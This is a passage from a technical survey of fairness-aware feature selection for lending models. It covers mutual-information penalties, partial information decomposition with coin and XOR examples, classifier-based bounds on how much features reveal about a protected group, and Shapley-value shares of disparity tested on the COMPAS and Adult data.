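Tests of selectors with a fairness term have mostly used scores based on a trained classifier, not on mutual information. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* selects features to maximize

accuracy − weight × unfairness

The researchers tried six measures of unfairness and five weights from 0 to 4, on three public data sets and one simulated one. The penalty reduced unfairness according to the relevant definitions but left the model with less information. Unlike I(X;A), this kind of score requires training a new model for every set of features, and a set that is fair with one classifier may not be fair with another.

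The choice of classifier can affect fairness even when features are selected partly by mutual information. In *Fairness-Aware Mutual Information for Feature Selection in Employee Attrition Prediction* (2025), Shakir combined mutual information with a limit on the difference in true positive rates between groups, and tested six classifiers on IBM's human resources data. A logistic regression designed to be fair reached 96% accuracy with a true positive rate difference of only 0.005. XGBoost and random forest, which combine many decision trees, also predicted well but showed disparities. Because the logistic regression had its own fairness mechanism, the best result is hard to attribute to the feature selection.

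Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a weight in advance. They use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines sets of features, to optimize the model's simplicity, performance and fairness at the same time. They compared it with three baselines, one of them from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, on 15 data sets, a much broader test than most methods of this kind receive. But the search is guided by the performance of trained models, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the simpler mutual-information score would do.

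### Penalties during training

Instead of removing features, a lender can keep them all and penalize I(Ŷ;A) while the model is learning. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, minimize

(1 − α) × prediction error + α × fairness penalty

where α runs from 0 to 1. The difficulty is that neural networks learn by making small adjustments in whatever direction reduces this total. Most small adjustments don't push any applicant across the cutoff, so they leave the decisions, and therefore I(Ŷ;A), unchanged. The penalty then gives the model no indication of which way to move.

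Incremona and colleagues solve this by replacing each yes-or-no decision with the model's predicted probability, which responds to small adjustments. They also smooth the estimated distributions and average over several randomly thinned versions of the network to make the penalty less sensitive to noise. Their method's training time grew more slowly than the data set, while that of a baseline genetic algorithm grew faster than the data set.

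*MIFair* also uses predicted probabilities, and estimates the penalty from counts in each small batch of training records. Using probabilities in place of decisions can hide a disparity. Suppose the model gives everyone in group 1 a 52% probability of repaying, half of group 2 a 60% probability, and the other half 44%. Both groups average 52%, so a penalty calculated this way is zero. With a cutoff of 50%, the bank approves all of group 1 but only half of group 2. A lender that trains with such a penalty still has to check the decisions. Xu, whose penalty targets equalized odds, reports the gap in error rates alongside the information for a similar reason.

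The MIFair paper compares its penalty with an earlier one based on kernel density estimation, using the Adult data divided into 20 subgroups. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.6%. At the strongest reported setting, MIFair's accuracy was 78.8%, and the information between decisions and subgroup had fallen by 84%. The earlier method left slightly more of that information and was only 60.2% accurate. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and have no disparity, so beating the earlier method at that setting means little. It is more useful to compare MIFair's model with this constant prediction, which it beat by about 4 points, down from about 10 without a penalty.

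Feature selection has practical advantages over these penalties. It does not depend on a particular classifier, so a lender can choose the features once and train any model on them. If the selected set carries little information about group, the data-processing inequality limits the disparity of every such model, at least for the population that supplied the data. A training penalty affects only the model trained with it, so the lender must apply it again with each retraining. Selection also ensures that the model never uses an excluded feature, which an auditor can confirm from the list of inputs. With a penalty, the model may still use ZIP code in a reduced or altered way that is hard to inspect. Both approaches need data on the protected attribute during development, but not when the lender decides on a new application.

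Penalties act on the model's output, so they can suppress a feature's effect on disparity while keeping the useful part of the feature. They also work where there is no sensible list of features to choose from, as with photographs, where feature selection could only remove individual pixels. In MIFair's tests on photographs of faces, the model had to identify hair colour without its predictions depending on sex or on whether the person was chubby. The strongest penalty cut the information between predictions and these attributes by 96% and reduced accuracy by 9.1%.

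## Group information that features carry only together or in duplicate

A selection score that penalizes each feature for its own information about group, I(Xₖ;A), does not control the limit on disparity, which depends on the information about A in the whole selected set. That information can be less than the sum of the separate scores, because features may duplicate each other, or more, because two features that are each independent of A can determine it when combined.

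*Partial information decomposition* separates information that features duplicate from information they carry only together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, trace it to a 2010 paper by Williams and Beer and illustrate the distinction with two letters. The reader needs only one letter if both contain the same message, but needs both if one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it. Standard information theory has no separate measures for these two situations.

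### Four parts and three equations

For two features, the decomposition splits the information about group into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;A) = Uni₁ + Uni₂ + Red + Syn

Uni₁ is the *unique* information that only X₁ provides, and Uni₂ is the same for X₂. Red is the *redundant* information that either feature provides. Syn is the *synergistic* information that only the two together provide. A feature on its own supplies its unique information and the redundant information:

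I(X₁;A) = Uni₁ + Red

I(X₂;A) = Uni₂ + Red

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives what X₁ adds for someone who already has X₂:

I(X₁;A|X₂) = Uni₁ + Syn

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three independent equations, so it needs a separate definition of one part to determine the other three. In simple cases, requiring that no part be negative is enough to determine all four.

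### Three cases with fair coins

*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) describes university admissions using two independent bits, A and U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Here A is a student's group, U stands for ability, and the features are scores in two courses.

Suppose first that both scores equal A + U, so that members of group 1 get an extra point for the same ability. A student who scores 0 must be in group 0, and one who scores 2 must be in group 1. The half of students who score 1 are equally likely to be in either group. Each score carries half a bit about A. The pair also carries half a bit, because the second score is a copy of the first. Since X₁ adds nothing to X₂, both Uni₁ and Syn are zero, and the half bit is all redundant.

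Suppose the second course gives nobody an extra point, so X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U. The second score is independent of group, but subtracting it from the first gives A exactly, so the pair carries a full bit about A. Because I(X₂;A) is zero, Uni₂ and Red must both be zero. Half a bit is unique to X₁ and the other half is synergistic.

In the third case, A = X₁ XOR X₂. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Each feature is 1 for half of each group, so it reveals nothing about the group by itself, but the two features together determine the group.

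| | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Unique to X₁ | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = X₂ = A + U | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X₁ = A + U, X₂ = U | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A = X₁ XOR X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All values are in bits, and X₂ has no unique information in any of the three cases.

Perfect XOR relationships are probably rare in lending data, but weaker synergy can arise easily. In Liu and colleagues' income table, income and sex shared no information overall but about 0.06 bits within employment sectors. By the equations above, all of that information is synergy between income and sector.

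### Why testing one feature at a time fails

In the XOR case, I(X;A) is zero for each feature alone, so a screen based on it passes both features, however strict the threshold. A selection score with the penalty λI(Xₖ;A) doesn't penalize either feature, for the same reason. With the two copies of A + U, the score penalizes too much, because it counts the same half bit twice.

One remedy is to penalize each candidate feature by I(Xₖ;A|X_S), the information about group that it adds to the features already chosen. By the chain rule of mutual information, the penalties for the chosen features add up to exactly I(X_S;A), the information about group in the final set. But the analyst then has to estimate the link between candidate and group separately for every combination of the chosen features' values. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, many of which will contain few applicants or none.

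Drop-one analysis, the lenders' practice of removing one feature and retraining, fails when two features are copies of each other, as X₁ and X₂ are. Suppose the university admits everyone who scores at least 1. It then admits all of group 1 and half of group 0, a gap of 50 percentage points. If it removes either score and retrains, the new model uses the other score and admits the same people. The university would conclude that neither score contributes to the gap, even though the gap comes entirely from the two scores.

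Testing the finished model without retraining can mislead in a different way. If the model happens to use only X₁, setting everyone's X₁ to the same value removes the disparity. Dutta and colleagues point out that an admissions committee might respond by dropping X₁ and retraining on X₂, which would bring the disparity back.

Drop-one analysis can detect synergy when no features are duplicated. In the XOR case, removing either feature cuts the group information from one bit to zero, so the analysis would detect the model's use of that information, though each feature would seem responsible for the whole bit. But if the data also contain a copy of each XOR feature, removing any one of the four columns has no effect, and a drop-one screen passes all four. A lender could test pairs and triples, but 40 features form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and each test requires retraining the model.

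### Defining unique information

The coin examples are easy to solve because some terms are zero, but most data have no such zeros. In the neighbourhood example, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 live in the same area. Suppose that applicants' surnames fall into two types with the same 80/20 split, and that surname and area are unrelated within each group. Each feature then carries 0.278 bits about group, and together they carry 0.461. The equations imply that redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.096 bits, but they are consistent with any redundancy from 0.096 to 0.278 bits.

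The most influential solution comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, and starts from the idea that unique information must be useful for something. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains this as a challenge in which someone who sees only X₁ must prove that X₁ contains information not available in X₂. Suppose one gambler sees X₁, another sees X₂, and both bet on which group people belong to. X₁ has unique information if there is some bet on which the first gambler would do better on average.

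Each gambler sees only one feature, so the outcome depends on how X₁ relates to A and how X₂ relates to A. It does not depend on how the features relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that the amount of unique information should depend only on those two relationships. They therefore consider every imaginable population Q in which both relationships are the same as in the real one, and define

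Uni₁ = min I_Q(X₁;A|X₂)

where the minimum is over all such populations. The quantity being minimized is unique information plus synergy. Unique information is the same in every Q, so only synergy can vary, and the minimum removes as much of it as possible. Treating what is left as purely unique requires a further assumption, that some Q has no synergy at all. Bertschinger and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody should be able to detect synergy from the two separate relationships, since synergy is a property of all three variables together.

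In the XOR case, each feature on its own looks like a coin toss unrelated to group. A population of three independent coin tosses also fits this description, and in it I_Q(X₁;A|X₂) is zero. Unique information is therefore zero, so the full bit of group information in the real population must be synergy, as before.

The definition's result for area and surname is more debatable. Both features have the same 80/20 relationship with group, so neither gambler has an advantage and neither feature has unique information. All 0.278 bits are redundant, and the remaining 0.182 bits are synergy. Yet area and surname are separate clues that are wrong for different people, so one could reasonably object to calling all 0.278 bits shared. Liardi and colleagues report a similar criticism, that the definition overstates redundancy by artificially inflating the correlation between the features. For a lender,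 the totals matter more than the label. A lender that drops surname as "redundant" still reduces the group information from 0.461 to 0.278 bits.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 rival approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed about twenty properties that a good measure should have, and some of these contradict one another. The definition by Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies more of these properties than any other, but several rivals allow negative parts, which are interpreted as misinformation. An auditor who reports that two features share 0.2 bits about race therefore has to name the definition used, because another may give a different figure for the same data.

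### More than two features

With three features, the same information can also be available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together, and the decomposition has a part for every such arrangement. The number of parts rises from 4 for two features to 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. No lender could interpret a full decomposition of 40 features, even if it could compute one.

The definition by Bertschinger and colleagues does not extend to three features within this framework. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) suggest in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* that the difficulty may lie in the framework itself. For example, the three features could be two fair bits and their XOR, with all three values as the target. Any two of the values determine the third, so the total information is 2 bits. But each value is available either from its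 own feature or from the other two together, so there are three parts of 1 bit each, which sum to 3 bits. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with three or more features, two data sets can have identical parts but different total information, so no rule can recover the total from the parts in every case.

A lender can still compare one feature with all the others combined, treating the others as a single second source. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that a feature's unique information, measured this way, never rises as the comparison set grows. If it is positive, the feature provides information about group that the others cannot replace. A feature with zero unique information can still be unsafe to keep, since each copy of A + U has none but carries half a bit about group.

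The minimum also becomes harder to compute as the features take more values. Finding it is a convex optimization problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, but the problem has |A|(|X₁| − 1)(|X₂| − 1) free variables. With two groups, that is 2 for a pair of yes/no features and nearly 2 million for a pair of features with 1,000 values each. Combining 39 features into one source produces far more than 1,000 values.

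Recent work has reduced the computation needed in some special cases. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) provides direct formulas for any number of features, including the synergy that requires groups of exactly two, three or more of them. The formulas assume that the features and the target jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Race and sex are categories, so they do not meet this condition. According to the paper, most other estimators for continuous, non-Gaussian data handle only two sources.

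A cheaper alternative is the difference between redundancy and synergy, which needs no special definition:

Red − Syn = I(X₁;A) + I(X₂;A) − I(X₁,X₂;A)

The result is positive when redundancy exceeds synergy and negative when synergy is larger, but equal amounts cancel. Suppose A combines sex and race, each an independent fair bit. If each feature alone reveals sex but only the two together reveal race, there is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. The difference is then zero, the same as for two features unrelated to A.

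### Weak signals in real data

In real data, the most common problem is probably a large number of weak signals. *Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2007) cites figures showing that 74% of women looked for health or medical information online, compared with 58% of men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, knowing whether a person did this gives about 0.02 bits of information about their sex, and a guess based on it would be right 58% of the time. Twenty-five signals of the same strength, independent of one another within each sex, would raise the accuracy to about 80%.

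Hu and colleagues built a predictor that works in much this way. It first uses a web page's content to estimate the mix of sexes and ages among its readers. It then combines the estimates for all the pages a person has visited and, because many histories contain only a few pages, adjusts the result using people with similar histories. On real browsing records, it improved macro F1 over simpler methods by up to 30.4% for sex and 50.3% for age. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and averages over the groups. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the predictions were right.

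Hu and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of tens of thousands of blogs that used writing style to identify bloggers' sex with 80.1% accuracy and which of three age bands they belonged to with 76.2% accuracy.

A larger browsing study, *Who Does What on the Web* (Goel, Hofman and Sirer, 2012), covered attributes that lenders worry about more. It used a year of records from about 250,000 members of a Nielsen panel, roughly representative of Americans online. The median member had 5,100 page views. Some individual differences between groups were modest. For example, women spent nearly 30% of their page views on social media, and men about 20%. Complete browsing histories were still a strong signal of ethnicity and household income.

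Medical images are the most extreme case. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained a neural network to predict patients' sex from chest X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about sex, so nearly all of this information must come from combinations of pixels.

In the same study, the Adult census features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. This is weak evidence of a joint effect, because Sharma found that the household roles "husband" and "wife" are proxies for sex by themselves. The COMPAS features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69.

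### Predicting the group from the whole set

Ceccon and colleagues' method is also the most practical check on a selected set. An analyst trains a classifier to predict A from all the selected features together, then tests it on people outside the training data. This avoids the decomposition. It counts a duplicated signal once and can detect information that only combinations of features carry, but it does not distinguish redundancy from synergy.

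AUC measures ranking, whereas the limits on disparity are in bits. To get bits, the analyst can use the classifier's *cross-entropy loss*, which most software already reports. If q(a|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to group a for someone with features x, the loss is

L = −Σ p(x,a) log₂ q(a|x)

The conditional entropy H(A|X) has the same form, with the true probability p(a|x) in place of q(a|x). The difference between them is

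L − H(A|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(a|x) log₂ [ p(a|x) / q(a|x) ]

The inner sum is never negative and is zero only when the classifier's probabilities are correct. So H(A|X) is at most L, and since I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X),

I(X;A) ≥ H(A) − L

In the neighbourhood example, H(A) is 1 bit. A classifier that correctly gives an 80% probability to the majority group in each area has a loss of 0.722 bits, and the bound equals the true value of 0.278 bits. One that gives 60% is too cautious, and its loss of 0.854 bits yields a bound of 0.146. One that gives 99% is overconfident, and its loss of 1.340 bits yields a bound of −0.340, which is valid but uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

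A weak classifier therefore makes the features look less revealing than they are. In the XOR case, ordinary logistic regression fails because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and no such sum predicts an XOR. At best it gives everyone a 50% probability, for a loss of 1 bit and a bound of zero. A small decision tree that splits on X₁ and then on X₂ predicts every group correctly, so its bound is 1 bit. A lender that ran the check with logistic regression but made decisions with a tree-based model could miss information that the tree-based model was able to use. Ceccon and colleagues used logistic regression for their tabular data, so the COMPAS figure of 0.69 may be too low.

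To guarantee a small approval gap, a lender needs an upper bound on I(X;A), but the check gives only a lower bound. If one classifier finds only 0.001 bits, a better one might find more. Trying several kinds of classifier, including some at least as flexible as the lending model, makes a low result more convincing but still doesn't guarantee a small gap.

A high result is easier to interpret, because any classifier that predicts group could also be used as a lending rule. If it labels 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 as "group 1", a bank that approved exactly those people would have an approval gap of 60 percentage points. The features therefore allow a gap at least that large, though an actual lending model may not produce it.

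The bound holds for true averages, which a finite test sample only approximates. Testing on the training records would be much worse, because a flexible classifier can memorize each person's group, which lowers its loss and makes the features look more revealing than they are. For the same reason, an analyst who tries many classifiers should choose among them on one set of records and measure the chosen classifier's loss on another.

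Ceccon and colleagues also provide evidence that the check predicts how real models behave. In the training data, they changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable, then tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. They measured how much more often the models recognized favourable cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Where the features predicted group well, this gap grew from 8 to 55 percentage points for sex in the Adult data and from 1 to 48 for the X-rays. It did not change significantly for race in COMPAS and in a set of US employment records, where the AUCs were below 0.7. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has difficulty learning to treat them differently. The study covered only eight combinations of data set and attribute, but removing features correlated with sex from the Adult data also weakened the effect, which makes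 a coincidence less likely.

That removal procedure is one way to respond when a set fails the check. It deletes the feature most correlated with A, trains a new group classifier on the rest, and repeats until the classifier does no better than chance. It accounts for combinations of features when deciding whether to stop, but not when choosing which feature to delete. XOR features are individually uncorrelated with group, so the procedure would delete every feature with even a slight correlation before it reached them. With logistic regression as the group classifier, it would stop before deleting either XOR feature.

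## Dividing disparity among features

A classifier trained to predict group shows how much a set of features reveals about it, but a lender that wants to reveal less still has to decide which feature to drop. The effect of dropping one depends on which others stay, since features can duplicate each other's information or carry some of it only in combination. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, Khodadadian, Nafea, Ghassami and Kiyavash therefore score whole subsets of features first. They then divide each total among the individual features using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature gets a share of accuracy and a share of discrimination, both calculated from the data without training a model.

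### What the measures must satisfy

Let X_S be a subset of the features and X_R the remaining ones. Khodadadian and colleagues want a measure of accuracy that is never negative and never falls when the subset grows. It must also be zero exactly when X_S adds no information about the label Y given A and X_R.

Plain mutual information, I(X_S;Y), fails the last requirement. If two features are copies, neither adds anything to the other, but each has as much mutual information with the label as the pair does. Unique information, the part that only X_S provides, fails because it leaves out what X_S provides only in combination with other features. If the label is the XOR of two very slightly biased coins, each coin has almost no unique information about the label, although removing either one makes the label almost unpredictable.

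The measure of discrimination must also be non-negative and never fall when the subset grows, and it must be zero in three cases:

- X_S is independent of Y, so it is irrelevant to the task.
- X_S is independent of A, so it cannot act as a proxy.
- X_S is independent of A among people with the same label.

I(X_S;A) violates the first and third conditions, and I(X_S;A|Y) violates the first and second. For example, if men and women bought different colours of phone case and colour had nothing to do with repayment, both quantities would be positive for colour even though it does not help to predict the label.

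### The two coefficients

The accuracy coefficient of a subset is

v_Acc(X_S) = I(Y;X_S|A,X_R)

This is the information about the label that an analyst who knows A would lose by deleting X_S from the full set. In partial information decomposition, it is the unique information in X_S plus its synergy with everything else.

The discrimination coefficient is a product:

v_D(X_S) = Red(Y;X_S,A) × I(X_S;A) × I(X_S;A|Y)

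The first factor is the redundant information about the label, which X_S and the protected attribute both provide. Each factor is zero in one of the three required cases, so the product is zero in all of them. None of the factors decreases when the subset grows, so the product doesn't either.

In the neighbourhood example, area is the only feature, and group is related to repayment only through area. The redundant information is therefore all of I(Y;A), about 0.010 bits. Multiplying it by 0.278 and 0.268 gives a discrimination coefficient of about 0.0008. The accuracy coefficient is I(Y;X|A), or 0.019 bits.

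### Averaging over subsets

To find a feature's Shapley value, imagine the features joining the set one at a time in random order, and average what this feature adds when it arrives. The formula for feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every subset T that does not contain i.

In the admissions example, where X₁ = A + U and X₂ = U, the first score alone carries half a bit of information about group, the second carries none, and the two together carry one bit. If X₁ is added first, it contributes half a bit and X₂ contributes the other half. If X₂ is added first, it contributes nothing and X₁ contributes the whole bit. Averaging the two orders gives X₁ three-quarters of a bit and X₂ a quarter, because X₂ helps to decode X₁.

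Shapley shares always add up to the total, and two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares. Khodadadian and colleagues apply the rule to both coefficients and combine the results into a score for each feature:

score = φ_Acc − α φ_D

The user sets α, which plays the same role as λ in the selection scores based on mutual information.

The averaging partly undoes the requirement that a feature which adds nothing should get zero. Suppose only X₁ affects repayment, and X₂ is merely correlated with X₁. The accuracy coefficient of X₂ is zero, as required. But deleting both features loses more than deleting X₁ alone, because X₂ could have partly replaced X₁. The Shapley rule gives X₂ half of that difference. The accuracy shares would be the same if v_Acc were I(X_S;Y|A), because a feature adds the same amount under either measure when the joining order is reversed between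 them.

### Tests on simulated and real data

For the first test, Khodadadian and colleagues drew up a causal graph with five features and chose the probabilities at random. They calculated the coefficients from the resulting distribution, then trained a neural network with all the features and again with each one removed, repeating the procedure 100 times. They measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' distributions of predictions, which is zero when the distributions are the same.

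Features 3 and 4 had by far the largest accuracy shares, at 0.045 and 0.031, and removing either raised the prediction error most. Feature 1 had the largest discrimination share, nearly twice that of feature 5 and about 30 times that of the other three. Removing it left the least bias. The 100 repetitions averaged out the randomness in splitting the data and training the network, but they all used the same graph and probabilities, so the experiment is one successful case.

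The second test used 5,334 of the COMPAS records, 3,247 for Black defendants and 2,087 for white defendants, with rearrest as the label. The five features were age, charge degree, sex, number of prior offences and length of stay in jail, each grouped into two or three categories. The table shows each feature's shares and the resulting scores. When α is zero, the score equals the accuracy share.

| Feature | Accuracy share (thousandths) | Discrimination share (millionths) | Score at α = 2,000 (thousandths) | Score at α = 5,000 (thousandths) |
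|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 36.1 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 10.9 |
| Length of stay | 18.3 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 6.7 |
| Age | 17.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 | −12.6 |
| Sex | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | −4.2 |
| Charge degree | 1.7 | 1.4 | −1.1 | −5.2 |

Age and prior offences have the largest discrimination shares, and removing either one left the classifier with the least bias. Removing sex or charge degree hardly changed the classifier's error, as expected from their small accuracy shares. Wang and colleagues had also singled out prior offences but did not test removing them.

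### Choosing α

Age ranks third of five when α is 0 or 2,000. It falls below sex at about 3,100 and below charge degree at about 3,400, and is last at 5,000. Prior offences rank first until α exceeds about 6,500, when length of stay overtakes them. They stay first that long despite having the second-largest discrimination share, because they are twice as useful for prediction as any other feature.

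Khodadadian and colleagues let the user choose α. One way to use the score is to keep every feature whose score is positive. As α rises, this rule drops charge degree first (at about 1,240), then sex (2,480), then age (2,940). Charge degree and sex have the smallest discrimination shares of the five features, but their accuracy shares are so small that even a light penalty outweighs them. A user could therefore drop both features to make decisions fairer and leave the disparity almost unchanged.

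Another option is to express both coefficients as percentages of their totals. Age then accounts for 37% of the discrimination and 23% of the accuracy, and prior offences for 31% and 46%. If the lender subtracts each feature's discrimination percentage from its accuracy percentage, which corresponds to an α of about 4,700, only prior offences and length of stay have positive scores. This avoids choosing α arbitrarily, but the scores must sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one feature gets a negative score, even in data where discrimination is negligible.

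A more informative approach is to use α to generate candidate feature sets, then train a model on each set and compare the models' accuracy and approval gaps. If the lender wants three features from the COMPAS data, every α below 3,100 selects prior offences, length of stay and age. Every value from there to about 8,400 replaces age with sex. Training models gives up some of the advantage of working without a classifier, but the lender trains only two instead of the 32 needed to test every subset.

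### The method's premises

Such large values of α are needed because of the product of three terms, which has no natural unit. If the published coefficients are in bits, converting them to nats multiplies the accuracy shares by 0.69 but the discrimination shares by 0.33, because the conversion rescales all three factors of the product. With α still at 5,000, age would move from last place back to third. A value of α that suits one data set can also be meaningless in another. In the neighbourhood example, the score for area reaches zero when α is only about 24.

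Multiplying the three factors also makes the product zero whenever any one of them is zero. In the example of the two schools, a bank that uses the bill record satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, and a bank that uses class rank does the reverse. Both features have a discrimination coefficient of zero. The lender therefore cannot tell from a zero which fairness criterion a feature satisfies, and decisions can differ between groups even when every feature has a coefficient of zero.

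The method assumes that A affects Y only through the features. In the COMPAS data, five coarse categories must therefore account for the whole racial difference in arrests. If police watched one group more closely, its members would be arrested more often than other people with the same age and record. No feature would account for that part of the difference, so no discrimination share would reflect it. The method also treats any cause of a protected attribute as protected, so if race is protected, the mother's race must be too.

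The number of subsets doubles with each feature, from 32 for five features to about 1.1 trillion for 40. The data become too sparse long before that. Even the COMPAS features, with at most three categories each, form 108 combinations, and splitting these by race and label gives 432 cells with about 12 people each. Using raw proportions would inflate the total accuracy coefficient by about 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits, according to the approximation for information that appears by chance. The reported shares add up to 0.078, so chance could account for about a quarter of them if they are in nats or two-fifths if they are in bits, and somewhat less if many of the combinations are empty.

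A high discrimination share also doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will help. Removal takes away only what the feature adds when it joins last, and that term has a weight of 1/n in the average, or one-fifth for five features. If a proxy is duplicated, each copy gets half of its share, but removing one copy has no effect. Removing a feature can never raise v_D, so the discrimination shares are never negative and cannot identify a feature whose removal would make the disparity worse.

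A follow-up paper, *Information-theoretic quantification of inherent discrimination bias in training data for supervised learning* (2025), replaces the single discrimination coefficient with several candidate measures and compares them against lists of desirable properties. The properties for demographic parity can conflict with those for equalized odds, and no single measure can satisfy both lists. A lender therefore has to choose one of the two criteria before measuring discrimination, whereas the 2021 coefficient is zero when a feature meets either one.

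The follow-up also proves that some of the candidate measures become equivalent after Shapley averaging, and that the averaging removes redundancy. It tests the measures by deleting features from real data sets and from many simulated ones, generated by a linear causal model with different patterns of correlation. These tests cover more than the single simulated distribution used in 2021, and they lead to guidelines on which measure to use with which kind of data.

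### With and without access to the model

The coefficients so far concern the labels in a data set, but auditors more often want to explain the decisions of an existing system. Dutta and colleagues define one measure for auditors who can run the system and another for those who cannot. Both measures use the Shapley rule to divide I(Ŷ;A) among the features.

The *interventional contribution* requires access to the model, because the auditor holds some features constant for everyone, reruns the model and records how much I(Ŷ;A) changes. The *potential contribution* needs only a record of the features, the decisions and people's groups. It replaces I(Ŷ;A) for each altered model with the redundant information about A that the actual decisions share with each subset of features.

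The two measures differ when features are duplicates. Suppose both course scores equal A + U and the university bases its decision on the first alone, so that Ŷ = X₁ and I(Ŷ;A) is 1/2 bit. The interventional contributions are 1/2 bit for X₁ and 0 for X₂, which correctly describes the model. The potential contributions are 1/4 bit each, because the data would look the same if the university had used the second score. The potential contributions are therefore more useful to a university that plans to drop a score and retrain.

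The interventional measure is more informative when one feature masks another. For example, a university might admit high-scoring members of one group and low-scoring members of the other. The two features are the protected attribute, X₁ = A, and a course score, X₂ = U, and the decision is their XOR. Both groups have the same admission rate, so I(Ŷ;A) is zero. The interventional contributions are 1/2 bit for X₁ and −1/2 bit for X₂. The negative value means that the score masks disparity that the protected attribute creates. The potential contributions are both zero, because there is no overall disparity to divide. An auditor with only the data could still discover the scheme by comparing applicants with the same score, because everyone admitted at that score belongs to one group and everyone rejected belongs to the other.

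The potential measure can account for human involvement, which the interventional measure cannot easily do. If an admissions officer adjusts the model's output and knows the applicants' sex, the decisions may contain information about sex that none of the recorded features carry. The potential contributions then add up to less than I(Ŷ;A), and Dutta and colleagues call the remainder unexplained disparity. They also simulated 10,000 applications in which a reference score by itself contained no information about sex. It still received a contribution, because knowing it made the test score more informative about sex.

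To reduce the computation, they suggest skipping some subsets of features. The redundant information never falls as features are added and never exceeds I(Ŷ;A), so once a subset comes close to that limit, the auditor can skip every larger subset that contains it.

### Shares from retrained models

A lender with enough computing time can avoid information measures and divide the disparity of trained models among the features directly. Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*, retrain a random forest on every subset of the features and measure the gap between groups each time. They repeat the calculation for a range of cutoffs, since a feature's effect on the gap can depend on the cutoff.

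In an analysis of 5,048 COMPAS records with seven features, age category contributed most to the difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. Among defendants under 25, 66% were arrested again and 70% were Black. Among those over 45, the figures were 24% and 42%. The estimates for prior offences were less certain and varied a lot between test samples. Age also had the largest discrimination share in the 2021 study, which computed it by a quite different method, without a classifier. The difference in false positive rates nearly disappeared at a cutoff of 0.8, an effect that a coefficient based only on features and labels cannot show.

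Pelegrina and colleagues then used the shares to select features. On the Adult census data, marital status and household role contributed most to the violation of equalized odds between men and women. The two features overlap, since anyone who is a husband or wife is also married. After the researchers removed both, the error rates of men and women moved much closer together. They did not evaluate how much accuracy the model lost.

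Unlike mutual information, a gap between groups has a direction, so a feature's share of the gap can show which group the feature favours. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) first compare the groups' outcomes and then divide each group's outcome among the features. The difference between a feature's two shares is its contribution to the gap, and they provide a statistical test of whether that contribution could be due to chance. They point out that the sign of each share also matters. If income raises acceptance for both sexes but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both worse off, whereas if marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role makes women better off.

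On the same census data, age and weekly hours penalized women in most versions of their method, while marital status penalized men. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that marital status was a leading source of the gap against women. The two studies define a feature's contribution differently, so both calculations may be correct, but a lender could draw opposite conclusions from them about the same feature.

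Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2024), in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*, again work without a trained model. They replace mutual information with a kernel measure of dependence, which avoids estimating probability distributions. In a simulated test, a feature and its copy received equal shares. On the COMPAS data, prior offences, age category and race had the largest shares. However, the shares measure dependence on the label and are only indirectly linked to fairness. A model's accuracy tended to differ more between the categories of sensitive features with larger shares. On COMPAS, the two rankings matched exactly, but with only three sensitive features, that would happen by chance one time in six. On the Adult data, the rank correlation was 0.94.

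Even without training, the calculation must cover every subset of features. For Adult, with 12 features and 4,096 subsets, it took about five hours on a laptop. At the same speed per subset, 20 features would take more than seven weeks.

### Objections to Shapley shares

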